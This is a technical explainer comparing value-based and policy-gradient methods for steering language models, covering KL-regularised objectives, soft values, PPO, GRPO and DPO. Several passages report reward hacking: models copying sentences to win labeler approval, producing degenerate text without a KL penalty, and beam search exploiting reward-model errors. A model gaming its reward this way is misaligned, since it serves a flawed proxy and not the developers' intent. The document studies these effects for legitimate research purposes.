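# Value-based and policy-gradient approaches to steering language models

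## What is being compared?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Without further training, its output resembles the text it learned from, which is often not the answer a user needs. Steering a model means changing which answers it tends to produce, so that more of them are helpful, correct or harmless. Developers mainly do this in one of two ways. They can train the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make highly rated answers more probable. Or they can leave the weights unchanged, train a separate function to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out, and use those predictions to adjust the choice of each next piece.

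Whether a steering method is value-based is separate from whether it is detachable from the model, but the two properties often occur together in practice. Developers who change the model's weights mostly use policy-gradient learning, while those who adjust its word choice without changing the weights mostly use value functions.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies range from about 32,000 to 150,000 tokens (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). At each step, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the answer.

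Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through reward, has its own words for this. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so a language model is a policy already. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

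$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model before steering is the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Steering also needs a measure of what counts as a good answer. In mathematics and programming a rule can supply one: the final number matches the solution, or the code passes its tests. No such rule exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers train a reward model, a network that gives a finished answer a score $r$, on human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked this out on Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. With text, labelers compare answers instead of clips, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices:

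$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like Elo ratings in chess. If one answer scores one point higher than another, labelers should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions.

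A reward model also learns the labelers' shortcuts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Such a fault affects both kinds of steering, because both take the reward $r$ as given.

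### Reward against distance

Maximising the score alone works badly because a reward model learns from a limited range of answers, typically written by the base model or something close to it, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a penalty, because without one the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model against a classifier of positive reviews without the penalty, the model produced meaningless strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily".

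The standard remedy subtracts a charge for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL divergence measures how far the steered model's output distribution has moved. It is the average, over prompts and over answers that the steered model writes, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become:

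$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The log of a product is a sum, so this total splits into one term per token. Training software can therefore apply the penalty at each token and add the reward once, at the end of the answer.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence near 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the tuned model as under the base model, which averages to a factor of roughly 1.5 per token.

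The weight $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset divergence from the starting model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one gives the optimiser more freedom to increase reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At 0.03, one extra point of reward offsets about 33 nats of extra divergence. These values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

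The penalty keeps the model's text close to the base model's, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward. A coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' system once reversed the sign of the reward while the model was still being pushed toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write it whatever the prompt. The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

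Notation varies between papers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward, rather than the penalty, by a guidance strength equal to $1/\beta$. It also applies the trade-off to one token at a time rather than to the whole answer, which changes the best policy. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) sets a maximum divergence instead of penalizing divergence.

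### What a value function predicts

A reward model scores finished answers. A value function $V$ scores unfinished ones: it predicts the reward that the finished answer will get when a stated policy writes the rest. With $s$ for the prompt and the tokens so far,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \mid \text{the answer so far is in } s,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest} \,\right]$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward after adding a particular token $a$ and then letting the same policy continue.

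Suppose the answer so far is "The museum is", and the base model continues with "open" 75% of the time and "closed" 25% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 for answers that continue with "open" and 0.8 for those that continue with "closed". These averages are the $Q$ values of the two words, and the prefix has value $V$ = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If a tuned policy instead writes "closed" 90% of the time and then continues as before, the value of the same prefix rises to 0.74. A value is therefore incomplete without a named policy, and a value function for the base model may be inaccurate after the model is retrained.

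In most of reinforcement learning $V$ and $Q$ are different objects. A thermostat that switches on the heater does not fix the next temperature, which also depends on the room. $Q$ then has to combine any immediate reward with an average of $V$ over all the states that might follow, usually discounted because they lie in the future. With text the complications fall away. Adding "closed" to "The museum is" leads with certainty to "The museum is closed". No reward arrives before the end, and practitioners normally apply no discount. So

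$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = V^{\pi}(s + a)$$

where $s + a$ is the prefix with the token appended. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, already noted that the next state is certain when a network generates melodies and molecules. The equality holds for an answer that the model writes in one go. If a search engine or a user inserts text halfway, the next state is no longer certain and the two quantities separate again.

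A single network that scores prefixes can compare candidate tokens by scoring the prefix with each candidate appended, and decoding can then favour the tokens with higher scores. The score must predict a property of the finished text, as an example from *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) shows. The system had to end a line with a rhyme for "fear" at exactly the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but come too early. The system produced "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. Here the reward is 1 if the finished line has the desired property and 0 otherwise, so the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished line will have that property.

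This plain average under the base model is the expected value. Some methods instead use a soft value, which is $\beta$ times the log of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The soft value gives good outcomes more weight and comes from the theory of the optimal policy.

### Two distinctions, four combinations

Surveys of the field sort methods in two ways. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that optimise a policy directly and methods that estimate values and derive a policy from them. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for decoding (choosing tokens step by step), distinguishes between what happens in training and what happens while the model generates text. Combining the two distinctions gives a two-by-two grid.

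| | Acts in the weights | Acts during decoding |
|---|---|---|
| A value is learned | KL-regularised Q-learning | Controlled decoding |
| A policy is learned | PPO, GRPO, DPO | Proxy tuning |

- Controlled decoding trains a separate value network and uses its predictions to shift the token probabilities of a frozen base model.
- KL-regularised Q-learning fits a Q-function built out of the model's own probabilities, so that fitting it retrains the model.
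- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes tokens more probable when they lead to more reward than a learned value function predicted, and limits the size of each step.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces that prediction with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model.
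- Proxy tuning trains a small model and adds its log-ratio, the log of its tuned probability for a token over its untuned one, to the scores of a larger frozen model.

PPO is in the policy row although it also learns a value function, because that function is used only during training. The finished model generates text without it, so the developer can delete it.

The grid shows why only some steering components can be removed. Jaques and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, since they kept the objective and the general method, a form of Q-learning, the same and changed only whether the network's output included the original model's log-probability. With that term included, the network was a complete policy and could generate alone. Without it, the original model had to run alongside the network, and the software combined the two at every step. Only in this second arrangement can a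 developer remove the learned part and leave the original model working as before.

KL-regularised Q-learning shows that learning a value does not guarantee a removable part. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, define the Q-function as

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

and fit it to estimates of future reward, net of the KL penalty, by squared error. They never train the policy on a policy objective. It changes anyway, because its probabilities are inside the formula. The term $V_\theta(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, so it has no effect on which token comes next, and after training it can go. What remains is a language model with new weights, just as after PPO. Brown and colleagues in fact prove that their updates match those of a modified PPO. In tests on summarisation and dialogue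 with a one-billion-parameter model, the two did about equally well on the training objective.

Proxy tuning is the converse case. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) took the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had made with supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They subtracted the untuned 7-billion-parameter model's logits from the chat model's and added the difference to the logits of the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. This left the large model's weights unchanged but moved its behaviour most of the way to that of Meta's own 70-billion-parameter chat model. The steering came from ordinary policy training, yet it can be switched off by leaving out the addition. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extends the technique across model families, using a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo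 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B.

Whether a component can be detached depends on where it acts, not on the learning rule that produced it. A developer can also undo weight changes by restoring a saved copy of the original weights or subtracting a stored difference. But that difference applies only to the parameters of one kind of network, whereas a component that acts during decoding needs only the base model's token probabilities and, normally, a shared vocabulary.

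### From preference learning to 2026

The two approaches developed in parallel. Jaques and colleagues penalised divergence from a pretrained sequence model in 2016, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues combined the two ideas on a pretrained language model in 2019. In 2021 Yang and Klein instead steered generation with their prefix classifier, which left the base model unchanged. Training the weights then became the more common approach. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings and finished with PPO. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, and OpenAI used nearly the same recipe for ChatGPT. DPO followed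 in 2023, and controlled decoding and proxy tuning soon added more general methods for steering during decoding. With DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models, developers moved much of their training to rewards that a program can check. By 2026, Lambert reports, several leading open-weight models came from training a group of specialists, often nine or more, and distilling them into one network. Work on value-guided decoding continues, but Yang and colleagues find that policy gradients without a learned value function are the default and that value-based methods remain largely unexplored. Comparing the two approaches therefore means comparing a heavily engineered industrial practice with a much smaller body of mostly academic experiments.

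## Do a value function and a policy update aim at the same model?

Exactly one policy maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. PPO and similar methods move the model's weights toward that policy. A value function can reproduce it one token at a time, but only if it predicts soft values. Some of the best-known value-guided methods predict average reward instead, which leads to a different policy.

### The best policy

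For a fixed prompt $x$, the objective is a single average over the answers that the policy writes:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Now reweight the base model, multiplying the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \right]$$

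Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for $r$ gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. With that in place of $r$ in the objective, the base model cancels out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest possible score. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) derives the result this way. Any other policy scores below this maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

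Suppose the base model can write only two answers. Answer A has probability 75% and reward 0.2, and answer B has probability 25% and reward 0.8. Reweighting multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{0.6/\beta}$. The best policy writes B 38% of the time when $\beta = 1$, 53% when $\beta = 0.5$, and 99% when $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the higher reward. An answer that the base model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

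Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this reading, policy training is variational inference, which searches the distributions the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Guided decoding draws samples from the same posterior without storing it in any weights. Developers can therefore go wrong by choosing a bad target, usually through a bad reward, or by approximating a good target badly. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities of real training, such as reward rising roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

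### From whole answers to single tokens

The formula defines the best policy but gives no efficient way to sample from it. One exact method is to draw answers from the base model and accept each with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of attempts grows with the largest ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ and under the base model. If $\pi^*$ makes every token of a 100-token answer twice as probable, that ratio is $2^{100}$. Choosing one token at a time avoids this problem, because the ratio at each step is only 2, but it requires the next-token probabilities of $\pi^*$.

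These follow from the formula for whole answers. The probability that $\pi^*$ begins an answer with the prefix $s$ is the sum over all the answers that start that way, which comes to the base model's probability of $s$ times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its completions, divided by $Z(x)$. Dividing the result for $s + a$ by the result for $s$ leaves

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s + a\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right]}$$

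where the base model finishes the answer in both averages. Taking $\beta$ times the log of each average gives the soft values:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right], \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s + a\right]$$

The best policy is then the base model with each token's probability multiplied by $e^{(Q^* - V^*)/\beta}$.

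Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, get there from the other end, through the soft Bellman equations. These start from finished answers, where $V^*$ equals the reward, and work backwards one token at a time:

$$Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s + a), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Unrolling the recursion gives the closed form above, which Zhou and colleagues credit to earlier work. The formula uses only averages over the base model's own completions, so a developer can estimate soft values from those completions without first finding the best policy.

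The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward, minus future penalties, that any policy can achieve from the prefix $s$. It lies between the base model's average reward and the highest reward, at a point that depends on $\beta$. Suppose the base model earns reward 1 in 5% of completions from a prefix and 0 in the rest. The expected reward is 0.05, while the soft value is 0.08 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.70 with $\beta = 0.1$. The soft value is higher with the smaller $\beta$ because divergence from the base model is penalized less, so a policy can gain more by steering toward the rare completions that earn reward 1.

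The closed form holds only if the model chooses everything that comes after the prefix. Suppose the model calls a search tool that returns the needed fact half the time and nothing otherwise, for rewards of 1 and 0. No policy can influence the tool, so the true value before the call is 0.5. The closed form with $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.93 because it treats the tool's output as if the model could influence it. The backward recursion still works with tools if it takes a plain average over what the tool may return.

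### The value function inside a policy

Taking logs of the token formula gives the log-ratio identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is a token's advantage, which is how much its value exceeds that of the position before it. The identity gives the best policy from a perfect Q-function. It also gives every token's advantage from a perfectly trained policy and its base model, without a value network.

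Summing the scaled log-ratios over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, this sum is 0.37 for answer B and −0.23 for answer A. The difference of 0.60 equals the difference between their rewards.

The log-ratios leave one number per prompt unknown, $V^*(x)$. We can use them to tell which of two answers to the same prompt has the higher reward, but not which of two prompts the model will answer better. If rewards can also arrive midway through an answer, the ambiguity grows because every prefix has its own unknown constant. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) identifies this constant as the only part of a Q-function that a policy gradient cannot determine. A separately trained value function does estimate it.

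Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the converse too. They worked with a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent, up to a constant at each step, to a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. Adapted to a base model, their condition is

$$V(s) = V(s + a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

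The best policy and its soft values satisfy this condition for every token after every prefix, including tokens that are poor choices. Conversely, any policy and value function that satisfy it everywhere, and match the reward at the end, must be the optimal pair. Since the condition doesn't depend on who wrote the text, Nachum and colleagues could train on old data as well as fresh samples. They could also use one network as both policy and value function.

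Schulman and colleagues went further and compared the training steps. They wrote the Q-function as a value $V$ plus $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the form that Brown and colleagues later adopted for language models, and fitted it to observed returns by squared error. The gradient of that error is $\beta$ times the policy gradient of the penalised reward, plus the ordinary gradient for fitting $V$. Under these conditions, Q-learning and a policy-gradient method with a learned value function change the weights in the same direction at every step, on average.

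For language models, the best-known version is in *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). *From r to Q* shows that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward, so its logits are already a soft Q-function. (The paper's $Q^*$ includes the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting it gives the $Q^*$ used here, up to a constant at each prefix.) The theorem applies even to badly trained models, so the implied reward may not be the one the developers intended.

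Rafailov and colleagues also looked for this hidden Q-function in a real model. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons between whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then put two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios dropped at the wrong words and changed little elsewhere, although the training data had never marked individual words. They report only a handful of examples, which they call qualitative.

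Their second test used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. If the model's log-probabilities contain values, searching for probable text should also find text with high reward. With five beams, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often. With more beams, that rate fell and the summaries became far too long, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the model's learned reward.

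### Where practice departs from the theory

The results about a shared optimum assume that the network can represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Korbak and colleagues warn that it may not be able to, in which case the choice of method affects the outcome. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) compares two losses with the same ideal target. Maximising penalised reward minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which mostly penalises the policy for writing answers that $\pi^*$ makes improbable and penalises it little for leaving out some good ones. Fitting the log-ratio identity by least squares instead minimises the squared log of $\pi/\pi^*$, averaged over the answers in the training data. A network that can't match $\pi^*$ may settle on a different compromise under each loss.

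The training steps also match only if the current policy generated the training data, and in large-scale training it often didn't. Zhang describes systems in which some machines keep generating text with an older copy of the model while others update the weights. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. Zhang's method removes the mismatch by penalising divergence from whichever copy generated the data. This changes the target, because the penalty no longer measures divergence from the original base model.

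Details of the algorithms also matter. In the derivation by Schulman and colleagues, the value error has a weight of $1/\beta$ relative to the policy gradient. They used a $\beta$ of 0.01 in their experiments on Atari games, which gives a weight of 100, but a weight of 0.5 normally worked. Training was unstable at 100, and they had to rescale the gradients to make Q-learning behave like its policy-gradient counterpart. The proof by Brown and colleagues covers a version of PPO that penalises divergence from the previous policy, but not the common version that clips each update.

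Errors in a value function can also build up over a long answer. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the reward forbids c, so $\pi^*$ writes a and b equally often. Suppose a learned value function overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%. The chance of an a then rises from 50% to 52.4%. Over 10,000 letters, the guided model writes the letter a about 5,240 times, nearly five standard deviations above the average of 5,000 under $\pi^*$.

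Rohatgi and colleagues show that this build-up disappears when the value function is consistent, meaning that its scores are the exact values for some reward, even if it's the wrong one. A network that scores each prefix separately isn't guaranteed to be consistent, but the values implied by a policy's log-ratios always are, because the policy's probabilities add up to one at every step. A policy can still be wrong, but its errors don't compound in this way.

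### Expected values or soft values?

Controlled decoding uses the same multiplication as the optimal policy with a different value inside it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[r \mid s + a\right]$$

It averages the reward first and then exponentiates, whereas the optimal policy requires exponentiating first and then averaging. (Papers on controlled decoding write $V^*$ for the plain average, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

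Zhou and colleagues show the consequence with a small tree. At the first step, the model goes left or right, and the base model chooses each branch half the time. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, expected values give the left branch a weight of $e^{0.1/0.1} = 2.72$ and the right branch a weight of $e^{0.05/0.1} = 1.65$. Under soft values, the left weight is still 2.72, but the right weight is $0.05\, e^{10} + 0.95$, or about 1,102. If the model goes right, both methods choose the reward of 1 at the second step more than 99.9% of the time.

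| $\beta = 0.1$, equal branches | Expected values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going left | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Value of going right | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Chance of going left | 62% | 0.25% |
| Average reward | 0.44 | 0.997 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.16 | 3.65 |
| Reward minus penalty | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The expected-value policy stays closer to the base model, but that does not fully explain its lower reward. The best policy with the same divergence, 1.16 nats, corresponds to $\beta$ of about 0.26 and earns 0.53 instead of 0.44. Adjusting the guidance strength doesn't help, because at any positive strength the expected-value policy goes left more than half the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of going left approaches one and the reward approaches 0.1.

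Zhou and colleagues also argue that if the base model rarely goes left, expected-value guidance ends up further from it than soft-value guidance does. Their formula covers only the first choice. Over the whole answer, picking the 1-in-20 ending adds about 3 nats to the soft-value policy's divergence from the base model, so in the limit the claim holds only when the base model goes left less than one-twentieth as often as right.

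Expected values are misleading here because they are calculated as if the base model will finish the answer without guidance. Under that assumption, the right branch is worth only 0.05. But guidance also applies at the second step, where it nearly always leads to the reward of 1.

Mudgal and colleagues solve a token-by-token problem and don't claim to solve the whole-answer one. Their objective balances the expected reward when the base model writes the rest of the answer against the divergence of the next token alone. Their formula is the exact optimum of that objective, which they call "more restrictive" than the one behind PPO and DPO. They still compare methods by reward and divergence over whole answers, and they note that this favours PPO and DPO, which optimise that trade-off directly. The tree shows that the restriction can lead to a worse trade-off over whole answers, but it doesn't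 refute their theorem.

It does refute a stronger claim made in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), which uses nearly the same formula and states that this formula maximises expected reward under a limit on the divergence. The proof takes one step at a time and treats the gain from a token as if it depended only on the choice at that step. But an early token also determines which later choices the model faces, and in the tree all the gain from going right comes from a later choice. With the limit set at 1.16 nats, the formula gives a policy that earns 0.44, although another policy within the limit earns 0.53.

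Expected-value guidance is best understood as a single round of policy improvement from the base model. PPO runs many rounds and re-estimates the values as the policy changes. After one round in the tree, the right branch is worth 0.999 under the new policy, so a second round with fresh values would favour it. Plain averages are therefore less of a problem in training. *VIMPO* (2026), a training method without a separate value network, uses the ordinary expected return, partly to avoid estimating future KL penalties. Guided decoding with a fixed value function has no second round, and the later guidance method *PITA* (2025) uses soft values, as Q♯ does.

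How much the choice between soft and expected values matters depends on the reward. They rank the tree's two branches in opposite orders because one branch offers a safe small reward and the other a risky large one. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in mathematics, the expected value is the probability of success and the soft value always rises with it, so both rank the candidate tokens in the same order. They differ in how strongly they favor the better token. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one token leads to success half the time and another always does, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better token by 2, while expected-value guidance multiplies them by 148. For success rates of 0.1% and 1%, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by 9.6 and expected-value guidance by 1.09. Expected-value guidance therefore favors the better token too weakly when success is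 unlikely and too strongly when it is likely, which may help explain why it moved much further from the base model than Q♯ did in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

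## How does a policy update change the model?

PPO, GRPO and related methods approach the best policy through many small weight changes. Each change makes the model's recent answers more probable if their rewards were above a baseline and less probable if they were below it. Individual weights barely change, but the model's behaviour can change a lot, sometimes in ways the reward doesn't measure.

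### One training step

A step starts with a batch of prompts. The model writes one or more answers to each, and a reward model or a rule scores them. The training software then has to work out which way to move each weight. It can't do this by differentiating the reward, because a test suite, for instance, returns only a pass or a fail. The policy gradient theorem differentiates the log-probabilities of the tokens instead:

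$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \sum_t \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The REINFORCE gradient uses $b(x)$ as the baseline for an answer's reward. Each step raises the log-probability of the answer's tokens if the answer scores above the baseline and lowers it if the answer scores below. Developers who want a KL penalty can subtract it from the reward.

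Any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it has a large effect on noise. The average doesn't change because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising one answer's probability lowers the others', and a constant added to every reward cancels out. To see the effect on noise, suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 10 and 11. Without a baseline, a step on either answer raises that answer's probability, by almost as much for the worse answer as for the better one. The better answer pulls ahead only on average, over many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, the scores become −0.5 and +0.5, so a step on the worse answer lowers its probability and a step on the better answer raises it. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe plain REINFORCE as unbiased but high in variance.

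The size of the gradient also differs between tokens. When the model draws a token, the gradient on that token's logit is one minus its probability. In a good answer, a token that had a 20% chance gets a gradient of 0.8, while one that had a 99% chance gets 0.01. Tokens that the model was already sure of, such as the second half of a common word, therefore contribute very little to the update.

The REINFORCE gradient is correct only for answers that the current weights produced. Generating answers is slow, so developers often take several steps on one batch, and from the second step onwards the answers come from a slightly outdated model. PPO corrects for this with a ratio $\rho_t$, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It maximises

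$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big) \right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the token and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the gradient disappears once the probability passes 12%. If its advantage is negative, the gradient disappears below 8%. The minimum keeps the gradient in place when an update has gone the wrong way, for instance when a good token has dropped to 7%. Clipping slows the policy down but doesn't limit how far it can travel, because the reference probabilities reset with each new batch. Only the KL penalty ties the model to its starting point.

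### GRPO on four answers

GRPO takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. The update therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

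If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so calculating the advantages would mean dividing zero by zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator and sets all the advantages in such a group to zero. Four failures give the same result. The prompt then adds nothing to the reward gradient, although a separate KL term can still pull the model back toward the base model. Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. With a success rate of 5% and eight attempts per group, they make up about two in three groups.

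The spread of rewards within a group also governs how fast training works. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average reward $R$ should rise in proportion to it, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026):

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa \eta\, \sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within groups, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. With pass-or-fail rewards, $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and only 0.1 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The model stops improving when $\sigma_R$ reaches zero, which happens when its success rate is near the share of prompts that the starting model can solve at least once in $k$ attempts. The Beam team fitted the constant on one run, and the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

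### DPO

DPO has no sampling step. It starts from pairs of answers in which labelers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Under the best policy, an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt. Putting these rewards into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant, and what remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the base model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

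The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into the probability of a preference. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step's weight shrinks as the gap between them grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of about 22,000 before the implied chance of the labelers' choice reaches 73%.

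DPO is a direct policy update because it changes the model's own weights and has the same ideal target as PPO. It is not a policy gradient, because it never estimates the average reward of what the current model writes. Instead, it trains on fixed pairs of answers, which another model may have written. Yang and colleagues class it as a non-RL method for this reason, and in practice it resembles supervised training with a contrast term. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. The freed probability may go to answers that no labeler has seen.

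### The value function inside PPO

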